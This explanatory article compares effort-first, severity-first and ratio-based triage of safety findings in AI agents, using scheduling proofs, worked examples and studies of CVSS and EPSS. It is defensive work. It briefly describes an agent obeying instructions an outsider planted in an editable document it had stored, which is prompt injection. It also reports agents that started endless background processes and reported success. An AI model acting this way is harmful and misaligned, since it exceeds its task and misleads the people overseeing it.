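# Effort-first versus severity-first triage in fixing AI system safety gaps

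## What does it mean to triage safety findings by effort or by severity?

Triage means deciding what to treat first when not everything can be treated at once. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to French medical services, which sorted casualties as immediate, urgent or non-urgent to save as many as possible. Software teams later adopted it for bug reports and alerts. Teams that run AI agents, meaning AI models that act through tools such as sending messages, running code or issuing payments, now need it for safety findings. A finding is a recorded safety or security gap in an AI system, which may come from a test, an audit, an incident or an outside report.

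Under effort-first triage, a team starts with the findings that are easiest to fix, often called quick wins. Under severity-first triage, it starts with the most severe findings, however much work they take. The choice matters when the most severe findings are not also the easiest to fix. For an AI agent, the easy fix may be a clearer sentence in its instructions, while the severe problem requires redesigning what the agent can access, so the rule a team follows can determine which it fixes first.

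### What a finding about an AI agent looks like

Some findings are in the code. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for agent software and begins with a short program that has three gaps. One of the agent's tools executes any code it receives, the program inserts user text directly into the agent's standing instructions, and the configuration file that connects the agent to its tools carries risks such as overly broad file permissions. Two widely used general-purpose scanners caught only some of these problems, such as the unsafe code execution.

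Other safety gaps come from how someone set the agent up. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a health-care technology company. One agent's start-up file held 12 keys to outside services. A second agent stored all its credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read.

A third group of findings shows up only when people use the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents e-mail accounts, chat access and the ability to run commands, then had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. Agents answered brief requests by starting background processes with no end condition, and reported success. One agent kept in its memory a link to a document that an outsider could edit, and it acted on new instructions the outsider wrote there. This is prompt injection, in which an AI agent reads an outsider's text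 as data and then obeys it as an instruction.

Findings also come from public records. *AgentXploit* (2026) draws 72 reproducible vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects from security issues and CVEs (publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities, each with its own identifier). Researchers and users also send in reports through company forms, bug bounty platforms and incident databases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve reporting systems, whose forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to make a repair they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, yet most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. So a team may have to track down missing details before it can judge either severity or effort. *FLARE-AI* also separates incidents, in which harm has already happened,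 from hazards and vulnerabilities, the conditions that could lead to an incident, and a triage list has to include all of them.

### Why findings outnumber fixes

A team's capacity is the amount of fixing work it can complete in a given period. Capacity runs short even in ordinary software. According to Zhao and colleagues, the Eclipse project receives about 91 bug reports a day and Mozilla around 300. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) estimated that about 94% of new issues in a sample from the Apache projects, and nearly all in a sample from Mozilla, joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Both samples cover issues in general, not only security flaws.

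AI now speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that in one month, partners in its Project Glasswing, who had access to the Claude Mythos Preview model, turned up over 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. The majority were not yet public. The paper's own estimates imply only about 470 additional public disclosures a month. Vulnerabilities usually aren't disclosed until they are fixed, so the gap suggests a large backlog of unfixed ones, though it doesn't measure the backlog's size.

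*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models how a backlog of findings grows and shrinks. Only discoveries that are valid and worth acting on join the backlog, and capacity limits how many are fixed and removed. Sorting the findings also takes capacity. In the model, when valid findings arrive faster than people can check and rank them, dangerous ones start to wait behind minor ones. This effect is plausible, but Faghani assumes it and does not measure it.

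Capacity is also hard to move between projects. In the Apache data, Stucke found that for 75% of projects, no other project had people who had shown the relevant expertise, so spare capacity elsewhere could not relieve an overload. Likewise, when one team owns an agent's payment code and another owns its instructions, spare capacity on one team cannot relieve an overload on the other.

The most direct figure for AI systems comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that customers fixed 38% of high-risk findings in language-model applications, the lowest share for any type of application. Limited capacity to make fixes explains only part of this. Cobalt's technology chief blames problems inside the models, which customers often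 cannot repair.

### Measuring the harm and the work

Severity is how bad the harm is if someone exploits the gap or the failure occurs. Likelihood is how probable that harm is in a given period. The harm rate combines them:

harm rate = severity × likelihood per day

A finding's harm rate is the expected harm per day while it stays open. A small daily overcharge can have the same harm rate as a ruinous data leak that happens once in many years, but triage by severity would put the leak first.

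Effort is the working time a fix takes, including testing and rollout, which often take longer than writing the change. Tenable's *Vulnerability Remediation*, a security vendor's documentation, counts both staff time and the cost of taking down a critical system to install and test a patch. *SHIELDS* (2026) describes AI agents that tighten operating system settings. Its triage step takes in a finding's severity and produces an estimate of complexity, so a team could record the two together. "Low" complexity means one to five minutes, and "high" means more than fifteen. That scale suits configuration edits, but fixes to AI agents can take much longer, and the estimate depends on which remedy the team is considering. Tightening the permissions on the credentials file that Maiti describes takes one command, while Maiti's fuller remedy, a separate proxy that holds every key so that the agent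 never has one, changes how each agent reaches outside services.

The running example for comparing the rules is a company whose customer-service agent reads e-mail, looks up orders and pays refunds. An audit of the agent has produced six findings. The numbers are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary points.

| Finding | Harm rate (points per day) | Effort (days) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Uncapped refunds | 40 | 8 |
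| B. Prompt injection through customer e-mail that leaks data | 60 | 30 |
| C. A missing log field | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D. Unclear instruction wording | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| E. A vulnerable library | 15 | 1 |
| F. No rate limit on a tool | 12 | 2 |

Finding F is that the agent can call one of its tools any number of times, so a loop or an attacker could run up costs. For simplicity, the example assumes that the six findings rank in the same order by severity and by harm rate.

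### The order of fixing and the decision to release

Deciding which finding to fix first is separate from deciding whether an open finding stops a release, though people often confuse the two. A blocking gate is a check that stops a release or action until the team fixes the finding or someone with authority grants a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed with the finding still open. An advisory gate reports the finding but lets the release or action proceed.

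Fixing the lowest-effort findings first and treating most findings as advice rather than as blocks on a release are separate policies, and a team can adopt either without the other. The company in the example could add the missing log field this afternoon and still hold its next release until it has dealt with the prompt injection. It could also put its engineers on the prompt injection today and keep releasing while they work. Apart from any effect on the number of fixes, blocking gates also determine who bears the risk until a finding is fixed.

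Zhang and colleagues' scanner handles confidence and severity separately. It labels findings BLOCK, WARN or INFO by confidence score, with BLOCK for scores of 0.92 or more. A separate setting, "fail-on", stops a software build when a finding reaches a chosen severity, so a finding labelled BLOCK doesn't necessarily stop the build. The paper describes the labels as confidence tiers in one place and severity tiers in another, which suggests the two ideas are easy to confuse.

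*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) separates severity from effort more cleanly, with test scenarios that involve a launch decision rather than a repair queue. A negligible finding permits the launch. A low-severity finding comes with an available patch, and the expected answer is partial mitigation. Medium and high findings involve material harm that nobody can resolve before launch, so the expected answer is to halt. Even here, severity alone does not determine the expected answer, because the scenarios also specify whether a fix is possible in time.

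### The case for the cheapest fixes first

The simplest argument for effort-first triage is that quick fixes close findings soon, and a finding does harm only while it is open. If the team in the example starts with B, every other finding stays open for thirty days, including a vulnerable library that the team could replace in one day.

Supporters add that one easy change can close many findings. Axonius' *What's the Best Bang for My Effort?*, an infographic from a security vendor, compares a single library update that closes 50 CVEs with six separate tickets that take 30 hours. Kodem's *Your AppSec Backlog Has a Shortcut. Here's How to Find It*, also from a vendor, describes a tool that groups open issues by the upgrade that would remove them. The tool leaves out major version changes and accepts only minor upgrades that resolve several high-severity findings at once. Both companies sell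 products built on this argument, but a list that counts fifty findings as fifty jobs does overstate the work when one fix closes them all.

Less evidence supports the morale argument for fixing easy gaps first. A team that closes a finding every day may see its progress more easily than a team six weeks into one redesign. SC Media's *How 'quick wins' can boost cyber agility and resilience*, a trade-press opinion piece, describes security staff who struggle to keep up with alerts, and long fixes across several departments that often give poor returns. That account of strain is believable, but it isn't evidence that quick wins relieve the strain.

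Few of these supporters would defend sorting by effort alone. Axonius sorts findings on a chart with two axes, risk reduction and total effort, and names the four quarters Quick Wins, Strategic Priorities, Noise and Resource Traps. A quick win on this chart must reduce risk significantly as well as take little effort. Findings E and F would qualify. C and D, which take the least effort in the example, would presumably count as Noise, although a team that sorts by effort alone would fix them first. Kodem likewise puts quick wins second, as a way to shrink what remains once a team has asked which flaws are dangerous.

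### The case for the most severe findings first

Advocates of severity-first triage argue that a few findings account for most of the harm. A count of closed tickets gives a missing log field the same weight as a data leak, so a team can report a good month without reducing its worst exposure. In the example, A and B account for most of the harm and are also the two largest jobs. A team that always picks the smaller job will reach them last, and may never reach them if new findings that are easy to fix keep arriving.

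The US government has adopted a version of this view. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). The directive ranks vulnerabilities by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw appears in KEV (the agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used), whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. None of these criteria concerns effort, but several concern likelihood, so strictly speaking the directive ranks by risk rather than by severity alone.

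*CART* (2026) describes an automated system that attacks language models to find their failures. It rates each failure on severity, blast radius (how far the damage spreads), reproducibility and confidence. A weighted sum of the four ratings sets a priority from P0 to P3, and the operator chooses the weights. The formula does not include the effort a fix requires.

Labelling findings by severity does not ensure that the most severe are fixed first. Stucke tested how well such labels separated quickly resolved items from slow ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Apache's volunteer projects scored 0.505, Mozilla 0.643, and Red Hat's security updates, which have service targets, 0.785. At Apache, the priority label therefore had almost no bearing on how soon work was finished. The three differ in many other ways, so the figures cannot show that stricter process caused the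 difference. Stucke then replayed the records with the same capacity but the most severe items first. Critical items spent an estimated 227 fewer days open at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla, assuming people can switch freely between items that belong to the same owner.

The claim about a vital few applies less clearly to AI systems. Cobalt's testers rated 32% of their findings in language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all their tests. When a third of the findings are rated high risk, a team that sorts by severity still has to choose between an eight-day job and a thirty-day job that both look urgent. Effort-first and severity-first triage each use only one column of the table, effort or harm. The ratio rule uses both, because the team first fixes the finding with the highest harm rate per day of effort.

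## Which order removes the most harm?

The ratio rule comes from scheduling theory. W. E. Smith published it in 1956 for a machine that has a pile of jobs and can work on only one at a time. In triage, the machine is the team and the jobs are fixes. Each finding does harm every day until the team finishes its fix, so a list of findings causes

total harm = the sum, over all findings, of harm rate × the day the fix is finished

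Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, prove that an order minimizes this total if and only if it ranks the jobs by harm rate divided by effort, highest first. The proof assumes that the team knows every finding on day 0 and works on one fix at a time, and that harm rates and efforts are known and constant.

### Proof by swapping neighbours

Take any order and pick two fixes that stand next to each other. The earlier one has harm rate h₁ and effort e₁, and the later one has h₂ and e₂. Swapping them makes no difference to the other findings, because the two fixes together still take e₁ + e₂ days. The fix that moves forward finishes e₁ days sooner, which saves h₂ × e₁. The fix that moves back finishes e₂ days later, which adds h₁ × e₂. The swap therefore lowers total harm exactly when

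h₂ × e₁ > h₁ × e₂, which is the same as h₂ / e₂ > h₁ / e₁

In the running example, severity-first puts B (the prompt injection) just before A (the uncapped refunds). If the team swaps them, A closes thirty days sooner, which saves 40 × 30 = 1,200 points, and B closes eight days later, which adds 60 × 8 = 480. The swap saves 720 points overall. Any order that is not sorted by ratio contains at least one pair like this, so it can't be the best.

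A graph of the combined harm rate of all open findings over time shows the same result. In the example, the line starts at 129 points a day and steps down whenever the team finishes a fix, and the area under it is the total harm. Each step is as wide as the fix's effort and as tall as its harm rate, so its steepness is the ratio of harm rate to effort. Total harm is lowest when the team takes the steepest steps first.

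Lenstra and Shmoys also show that pausing a half-finished fix to start another cannot lower the total if no new findings arrive. When new findings do arrive, a team in the middle of B should sometimes stop to fix an urgent new one. Finding the best schedule with such pauses is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Both simple rules are special cases. If all harm rates are equal, they cancel out of the comparison and the best order is the shortest fix first, because each fix delays its own finding and every finding after it. If all efforts are equal, the best order is the highest harm rate first, which is the same as severity-first as long as severity and harm rate rank the findings alike. An exercise in *Elements of Scheduling* shows that harm rate and effort play symmetric roles, since swapping the two for every job and reversing the order leaves the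 total unchanged.

### How the backlog decides between the simple rules

For the six findings from the audit, the three rules give these results.

| Finding | Harm rate ÷ effort | Day closed, severity-first | Day closed, effort-first | Day closed, ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Uncapped refunds | 5 | 38 | 12 | 11 |
| B. Prompt injection | 2 | 30 | 42 | 41.5 |
| C. Missing log field | 1 | 42 | 0.5 | 42 |
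| D. Unclear wording | 3 | 41.5 | 1 | 11.5 |
| E. Vulnerable library | 15 | 39 | 2 | 1 |
| F. No rate limit | 6 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total harm (points)** | | **4,480** | **3,080** | **3,019** |

Effort-first leads to within about 2% of the harm under the ratio rule, while severity-first leads to 48% more. The difference is almost entirely due to B, which takes 30 of the 42 days of work and, under severity-first, delays fixes for findings that together cause 69 points of harm a day. Effort-first puts B last, and the ratio rule puts it next to last.

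Effort-first does well on this list, which has only two trivial findings. Suppose the audit also finds forty half-day problems with a harm rate of 0.1 each. Together they add only 4 points of harm a day, but they take twenty days to fix. Under effort-first, the team fixes C and D, then all forty, before starting on E. The four larger findings, with a combined harm rate of 127, each wait an extra twenty days, and total harm rises to about 5,665. Under the other two rules, the forty findings go last and add 209 points to each total, bringing them to about 4,689 and 3,228.

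The ranking of the two simple rules has now reversed. Effort-first leads to 75% more harm than the ratio rule, and severity-first to 45% more. In this example, the two simple rules break even between 23 and 24 trivial findings. Effort-first does well when the largest job would delay many useful small ones, and badly when most of the small ones are barely worth doing.

### When new findings keep arriving

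In both versions of the example, the team eventually finishes the list, but under overload it never does. Suppose the team starts with the original six findings, and ten more arrive at the start of each five-day week, each with a harm rate of 0.5 and half a day of effort. The new findings alone take five days to fix, which is all the time the team has each week.

A team that works effort-first always has another half-day fix waiting, so it never starts anything longer, not even replacing the vulnerable library. A, B, E and F stay open as long as the arrivals continue, and about 127 points of harm continue to accrue each day.

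Under the ratio rule, the new findings score 1, which is below A, B, D, E and F, so the team closes those five first, by day 41.5. By then there is a backlog of ninety small findings, which together add about 45 points a day. The team then keeps pace with arrivals but never clears the backlog. Even just before B closes, when the backlog is near its full size, the open findings total about 106 points a day, still less than under effort-first.

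By day 41.5, a severity-first team has finished the same five fixes in a different order, so it ends in the same position, but with 1,461 more points of accumulated harm. In this case severity-first adds that extra harm only once, while effort-first adds more every day. With different arrivals, severity-first would also leave a finding unfixed forever. If each week brought one five-day finding with a harm rate of 16, the team would work only on those after fixing B and A, and would never reach the library, which has a harm rate of 15 and takes one day to fix.

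*PSBS* (2014), a paper on scheduling computer jobs by their estimated size, explains that always serving the job with the least work remaining minimises the average time from submission to completion, but that large jobs may never run if small ones keep arriving. Queueing theorists call this starvation. *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling* (Bansal and Harchol-Balter, 2001) reports that computer systems rarely use the least-work-first policy because people believe it penalises large jobs unfairly.

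How much a triage team should worry about starvation, where long jobs wait indefinitely, depends on its spare capacity. *PSBS* notes that starvation appears to be rare in practice. When a system has spare capacity, the queue of short jobs sometimes empties and a long job gets its turn, but under overload the queue doesn't empty. *Towards the understanding of human dynamics* (2008) models a person working through a list of tasks by priority. If tasks arrive ρ times as fast as the person can do them, and ρ is above 1, the list grows steadily and a fraction 1 − 1/ρ of tasks never gets done. When tasks arrive 10% faster than the person can do them, that fraction is about 9%.

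*Priority queues with bursty arrivals of incoming tasks* (2008) gives the same result in the form of a cutoff. In its baseline model, a task arrives with probability λ at each step and the top task leaves with probability μ. When λ exceeds μ, every task with a priority below (λ − μ)/λ waits forever. Priority in these models is unrelated to effort, but if a team gives short fixes priority, the long ones fall below the cutoff. Consistent with this, Stucke's study of software issue trackers concludes that reordering can protect a small urgent class of work but cannot clear the overall backlog.

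Two remedies keep a long job from waiting forever. The first is ageing, which raises a job's priority as it waits. *PSBS* describes a scheduler that simulates all jobs sharing the machine equally and serves whichever would finish first in the simulation. Every job eventually finishes in the simulation, so every job gets served. The second remedy is to reserve time. If the effort-first team in the example set aside one day a week for A, B, E and F, it would close all four, but this would take 41 weeks.

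The ratio rule can also leave a severe finding unfixed indefinitely. Suppose the harm rate of each weekly arrival were 1.5 instead of 0.5, giving each a score of 3. A team following the rule would close E, F and A by day 11, then work on small findings indefinitely and never fix B, the prompt injection. This order minimizes total harm, because thirty days spent on B would stop 60 points of harm a day but leave open sixty more small findings that together cause 90 points a day. The arithmetic is sound, so anyone who finds this result unacceptable is objecting to the measure or to the numbers used in it.

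### Harm rates that change over time

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) shows how a team could estimate a daily rate of exploitation for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The team starts from EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. It adjusts that probability for the organisation's own defences, then converts the result, P, into a daily hazard, −ln(1 − P)/30. A 10% chance over 30 days becomes about 0.0035 a day. The team then adds up the hazards that each possible action would remove and, where a cost estimate exists, ranks actions by hazard removed per unit of cost. This is the ratio rule, except that it counts expected exploits without weighing how much damage each would do.

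Shaffer and Voicu's model also lets the hazard change with a vulnerability's age. They fitted a curve to the timing of 1,362 KEV entries, and it falls after a vulnerability becomes public, as attackers move on to newer targets. At the steep end of the range they recommend, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of that on day 1. The fit leaves out 262 entries that attackers had exploited by the day of publication, so it describes only flaws first exploited after that day.

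A flaw that only the team knows about may have a low harm rate until someone publishes it, when the rate may jump. Suppose the company learns that a researcher will publish details of B, the prompt injection, on day 30, and expects its harm rate to triple to 180. The order based on today's ratios closes B on day 41.5, and total harm is about 4,399 points. Moving B ahead of A closes it on day 33 and reduces the total to about 4,114. B scores 6 at its later harm rate, more than A's 5, but a ranking based only on today's numbers would still put A ahead of B.

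Falling rates are easier to handle if they all fall together. Lenstra and Shmoys give a version of the rule for payments that lose value over time, and the same mathematics applies to harm. If every harm rate shrinks by the same proportion r each day, the best order ranks findings by

harm rate / (exp(r × effort) − 1)

This penalizes long fixes more heavily, because much of the harm will have passed by the time the team finishes them. With r at 5% a day, the missing log field moves ahead of the prompt injection. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends Smith's rule to a wider family of changing costs that meet certain conditions. If the harm rate for one finding jumps on a known date, that finding needs its own calculation, like the one for B. A team should apply the falling rate only where it has evidence of one, since there is little reason to expect an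 uncapped refund tool, for example, to become safer with age.

### Findings that depend on one another

Some findings are dangerous only in combination, but adding up harm rates treats each one as independent. If the prompt injection, B, could leak data only because the agent can call a tool without limit, then adding the two-day rate limit, F, would stop the harm from both. F would remove 72 points a day for two days of effort and score 36, ahead of everything else on the list, instead of the 6 it gets when scored separately.

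The opposite case is a harm that continues until the team has closed every route to it. If customer data leaks through two separate holes and either is enough, fixing only one achieves nothing. Suppose each fix takes ten days and the two together stop 60 points of harm a day. Each fix scores zero alone, but the pair scores 3, which is 60 points divided by 20 days. Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh (2016), in *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling*, extend Smith's rule to problems of this kind, where finishing a set of jobs brings a benefit that no single job does. They prove that the best order must begin with a set that has the highest benefit per day of work. The general problem is NP-hard, but their method finds an order that allows at most twice the minimum total harm. This guarantee covers harms that stop only when every fix in a set is finished, but not attack chains that any one fix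 would break.

Teams can also count the same risk repeatedly when findings are related. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of fifteen vulnerabilities in one web framework, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is 26% if the vulnerabilities are independent, but only 2% if attackers would exploit either all of them or none. An agent audit could have the same problem if it lists fifteen prompts that all exploit one weakness.

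### Harm that cannot be undone

A common objection to the ratio rule is that some harms should not be averaged. Say B's harm rate of 60 comes from a data leak that would do 60,000 points of harm and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each day. The rule treats that risk the same as 60 points of overcharges every day, although the company can refund an overcharge and cannot recall leaked data.

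Part of the objection has an answer within the theory. Suppose the company cares only about whether a leak ever happens. If leaks occur independently at constant daily rates, the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−the sum of each finding's daily leak rate × days open)

Minimizing this chance means minimizing the sum, which has the same form as total harm. When harm is irreversible, the best order therefore ranks gaps by leak rate divided by effort, instead of harm rate divided by effort.

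Fixing B first lowers the risk of a leak but delays the other five fixes. Under the ratio rule, B closes on day 41.5, and the chance of a leak before then is about 4.1%. If the team fixes B first, B closes on day 30, and the chance drops to about 3.0%. The delay adds 2,055 points of harm from the other five findings, even if the team fixes them in their best order. At 60,000 points a leak, the lower risk offsets only about a third of that. Putting B first makes sense if the company thinks a leak is about three times as bad as it first estimated, which is quite possible because the estimate was a guess.

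No order gets the risk below 3%, because the fix alone takes thirty days. If 3% is too high, the company has to take the agent offline or use containment, a quick measure that lowers the harm rate during the fix.

### A fixed launch date

Before an agent goes live, open findings may do no harm. If so, the order of fixes does not matter, only which findings are still open on launch day. The team has to choose the set of fixes that removes the most harm in the time available. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack within a weight limit.

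Suppose the launch is ten days away. If the team works by ratio, it finishes E and F in three days, leaving too little time for A, which takes eight. If it then does the small fixes D and C instead, it will have removed 29 points of harm a day by launch. Effort-first also removes 29. The best choice is A, E, D and C, which takes exactly ten days and removes 57. Severity-first also removes 57 if the team skips fixes that don't fit, but it removes nothing if the team insists on starting with B.

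With one more day, the team could finish E, F and A, removing 67, and the ratio rule would give the right answer again. The rule goes wrong when a large job narrowly misses the deadline. A team with a short list can catch this by comparing the possible combinations. The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but six findings have only 64 combinations. After the launch, any remaining findings start to do harm, so their order matters again.

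### Errors in the estimates

The calculations so far have used exact numbers, which no team has. If a team underestimates every fix by half, the order stays the same and the error adds no harm. Uneven errors can add harm because they can change the order. If the team thinks B will take eleven days when it takes thirty, B's apparent ratio rises to about 5.5. That moves B ahead of A and increases total harm by 24%, from 3,019 to about 3,754.

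*The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) calculates how much faulty effort estimates can increase total harm under the ratio rule. It defines α as the factor of the largest underestimate multiplied by the factor of the largest overestimate. With one worker, total harm is at most √α times the minimum. If the largest errors are threefold in each direction, α is 9 and total harm is at most three times the minimum. In the worst case, all the fixes appear to have the same ratio and the underestimated ones go first. No fixed procedure can guarantee a better result, even if it takes α into account.

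That bound assumes the team finishes every fix it starts. In practice, a team can stop and reconsider when a job estimated at three days runs into a second week, so the loss may be smaller.

Most teams also have more than one person fixing things. Ayalon and Cohen cite a classical result that, when estimates are exact and interchangeable workers each take the next job on the list, the ratio rule leads to at most about 21% more total harm than the best schedule. When α is at least 4, the worst-case factor is √α for any number of such workers. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a project summary from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, reports that ranking by harm rate over expected duration is nearly optimal when durations are random and several machines share the work. Engineers are less interchangeable than machines, so these results apply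 best to a group of people who could each do any of the fixes.

Ayalon and Cohen assume the harm rates are known, which is the less realistic half of their setup. With one worker, though, their bound still applies when harm rates are uncertain, because the order depends only on the ratio of harm rate to effort. Overstating a finding's harm rate tenfold misplaces it as much as understating its effort tenfold. If harm rates may be ten times too high or too low, they contribute a factor of 100 to α. If effort estimates may also be three times too high or too low, α is 900 and the guarantee weakens to a factor of 30.

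The same bound applies to the two simple rules, since each is the ratio rule with identical guesses in one column. Severity-first treats all efforts as equal. In the example with forty trivial findings, efforts range from half a day to thirty days, a factor of 60, so severity-first could allow at most 7.7 times the minimum harm on a list with that range. Effort-first treats all harm rates as equal. These range from 0.1 to 60, a factor of 600, so the limit is about 24 times the minimum. The actual losses in the example were far smaller, at 45% and 75%, but the worst case is worse for the rule that ignores the column with the wider spread.

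## Do severity scores pick out the flaws that matter?

To rank findings by harm rate, a team has to estimate how bad each harm would be and how likely it is. Public figures are available for flaws in widely used software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10. For likelihood, the team can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used.

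In the running example, only finding E, the vulnerable library, would have figures like these. They matter beyond that finding because researchers can compare them with years of recorded attacks to test whether ranking by severity leads a team to the flaws attackers later use.

### What CVSS, EPSS and KEV measure

A CVSS score can draw on three groups of metrics, summarized in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025). Base metrics describe the flaw itself: how an attacker reaches it, how complex the attack is, what privileges and user actions it needs, and how far it compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Temporal metrics change over time, for instance when someone publishes working attack code. Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score to its own systems.

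Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) report in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that most teams see only a Base score, because it is the only part of the severity score that the US standards agency NIST distributes at scale. A Base score does not rise when attackers start using the flaw, and it is the same whether the flaw is on a payroll server or a spare test machine.

EPSS is a machine-learning model that gives every published CVE a new probability each day. The third version, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, uses 1,477 inputs, including the flaw's age, the vendor, the type of weakness, published attack code, mentions on Twitter, the CVSS metrics and whether KEV lists the flaw. It learns from sensors around the world that record attempted attacks, including those that fail and those on targets that don't have the flaw. An EPSS score of 40% means a 40% chance that these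 sensors will pick up at least one attempt in the next 30 days. The score doesn't estimate how likely a particular company is to be broken into, or how much damage an attack would do.

KEV gives only a yes or no for each flaw. CISA started the catalogue in 2021 and adds a flaw when there is clear evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's patch. Evidence of exploitation is stronger than a prediction, but it comes only after someone has been attacked.

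None of the three includes the effort of a fix.

### Coverage and efficiency

Researchers usually judge a ranking rule by two percentages. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws and time to fix 100, and attackers will exploit 50 of the 1,000. If a rule selects 100 flaws that include 20 of those 50, its coverage is 20/50, or 40%, and its efficiency is 20/100, or 20%. A random choice of 100 flaws would include about 5 of the 50, so its coverage would be about 10% and its efficiency about 5%. Fixing all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but leave efficiency at 5%.

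Any rule can improve its coverage by selecting more flaws, so a fair comparison holds either the number of fixes or the coverage constant. Efficiency measures benefit per fix, so it is close to the score that the ratio rule uses. The two would match if every exploited flaw did the same damage and every fix took the same time. Neither is true, so coverage and efficiency test only how well a rule finds the flaws that attackers will use.

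### Predicting attacks across all published flaws

Jacobs and colleagues ranked about 192,000 published CVEs as they stood on 1 December 2022, then checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. The sensors recorded attempts against almost 8,000 of them.

Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more, rated High or Critical, would have covered 82.1% of the exploited flaws, but would have required fixing 58.1% of all CVEs, or about 110,000. Fixing flaws with an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, a threshold chosen to give almost the same coverage, would have required fewer than 14,000 fixes, about an eighth as many.

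They then held the number of fixes at about 15% of all CVEs. Fixing the most severe flaws, as scored by CVSS, gave 33.5% coverage and 6.1% efficiency. Fixing the flaws most likely to be exploited, as scored by EPSS, gave 90.4% coverage and 24.1% efficiency.

CVSS still did better than chance, because a random 15% of flaws would cover only about 15% of the exploited ones. The test probably makes EPSS look better than it is. Its developers ran the test, and the same sensors supplied both its training data and the record of which flaws were exploited, so an attack that the sensors missed could not count against it. The test also included flaws of every age, many with years of public evidence. A team deciding about a flaw published last month has much less evidence to use.

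### A fixed budget for newly published flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested that harder decision. They used archives to reconstruct each new CVE's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, so that later news could not affect the ranking. They removed flaws already in KEV, ranked the rest by CVSS and by EPSS, and selected the top 5% of each list. A selected flaw counted as a success if CISA added it to KEV within the next 180 days. The last column below shows how many successes a random 5% would be expected to include.

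| Flaws published | Number selected | Later added to KEV | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS on the 2025 flaws. CVSS caught one more of the 2026 flaws, but with only 11 to find, that is very weak evidence that it works better. Both beat chance in both periods.

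The CVSS results also depend heavily on how the team breaks ties. Base scores have only one decimal place, so many serious flaws score exactly 9.8. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored higher than that, and another 3,743 tied for the remaining 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws published earliest. Depending on the choice among tied flaws, CVSS could have caught from 3 to 9 of the 40, still well short of the 16 for EPSS. In the 2026 group it could have caught from 1 to 5, so the tie-breaking rule decided which system came out ahead.

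A team that fixes flaws "by severity" may therefore be choosing mostly by some other, unwritten rule. If engineers pick the easiest flaw among thousands scored 9.8, they are working effort-first within a severity-first policy. Breaking ties by EPSS would be an obvious improvement, though Martinuz and Ceravolo did not test it.

CVSS scores also vary with who assigns them. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the main public source, includes many scores from software makers and other organisations, and these made up most of the scores used in each period. When Martinuz and Ceravolo kept only the NVD's own scores, CVSS caught 1 of 40 flaws in one period and 0 of 11 in the other.

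For example, a week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS score of 3.5%, high enough for both lists. By day 30 the database had its own CVSS score of 8.8, which took precedence, so the flaw fell off the CVSS list. Its EPSS score had risen to 63.8%. CISA added the flaw to KEV in March 2026.

More than half of the flaws that later entered KEV were on neither list (21 of 40 in 2025 and 6 of 11 in 2026). Fixing every flaw on either list in 2025 would have caught the other 19 and taken 3,570 fixes. Doubling the EPSS list to 10% would have caught 20 with 3,837 fixes, so adding the CVSS list helped about as much as extending the EPSS list.

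These tests used the fourth version of EPSS. A fifth has been in use since June 2026, and its results may differ.

### How long known-exploited flaws wait

Coverage measures which flaws a team reaches within its budget, but not how soon. In *KEVGraph*, Omondi (2026) compared plans that fixed flaws in different orders across 924 open-source JavaScript projects. The projects' software packages contained 1,046 known flaws, five of them in KEV. Each step upgraded one version of one package, and a full plan took just over 400 steps.

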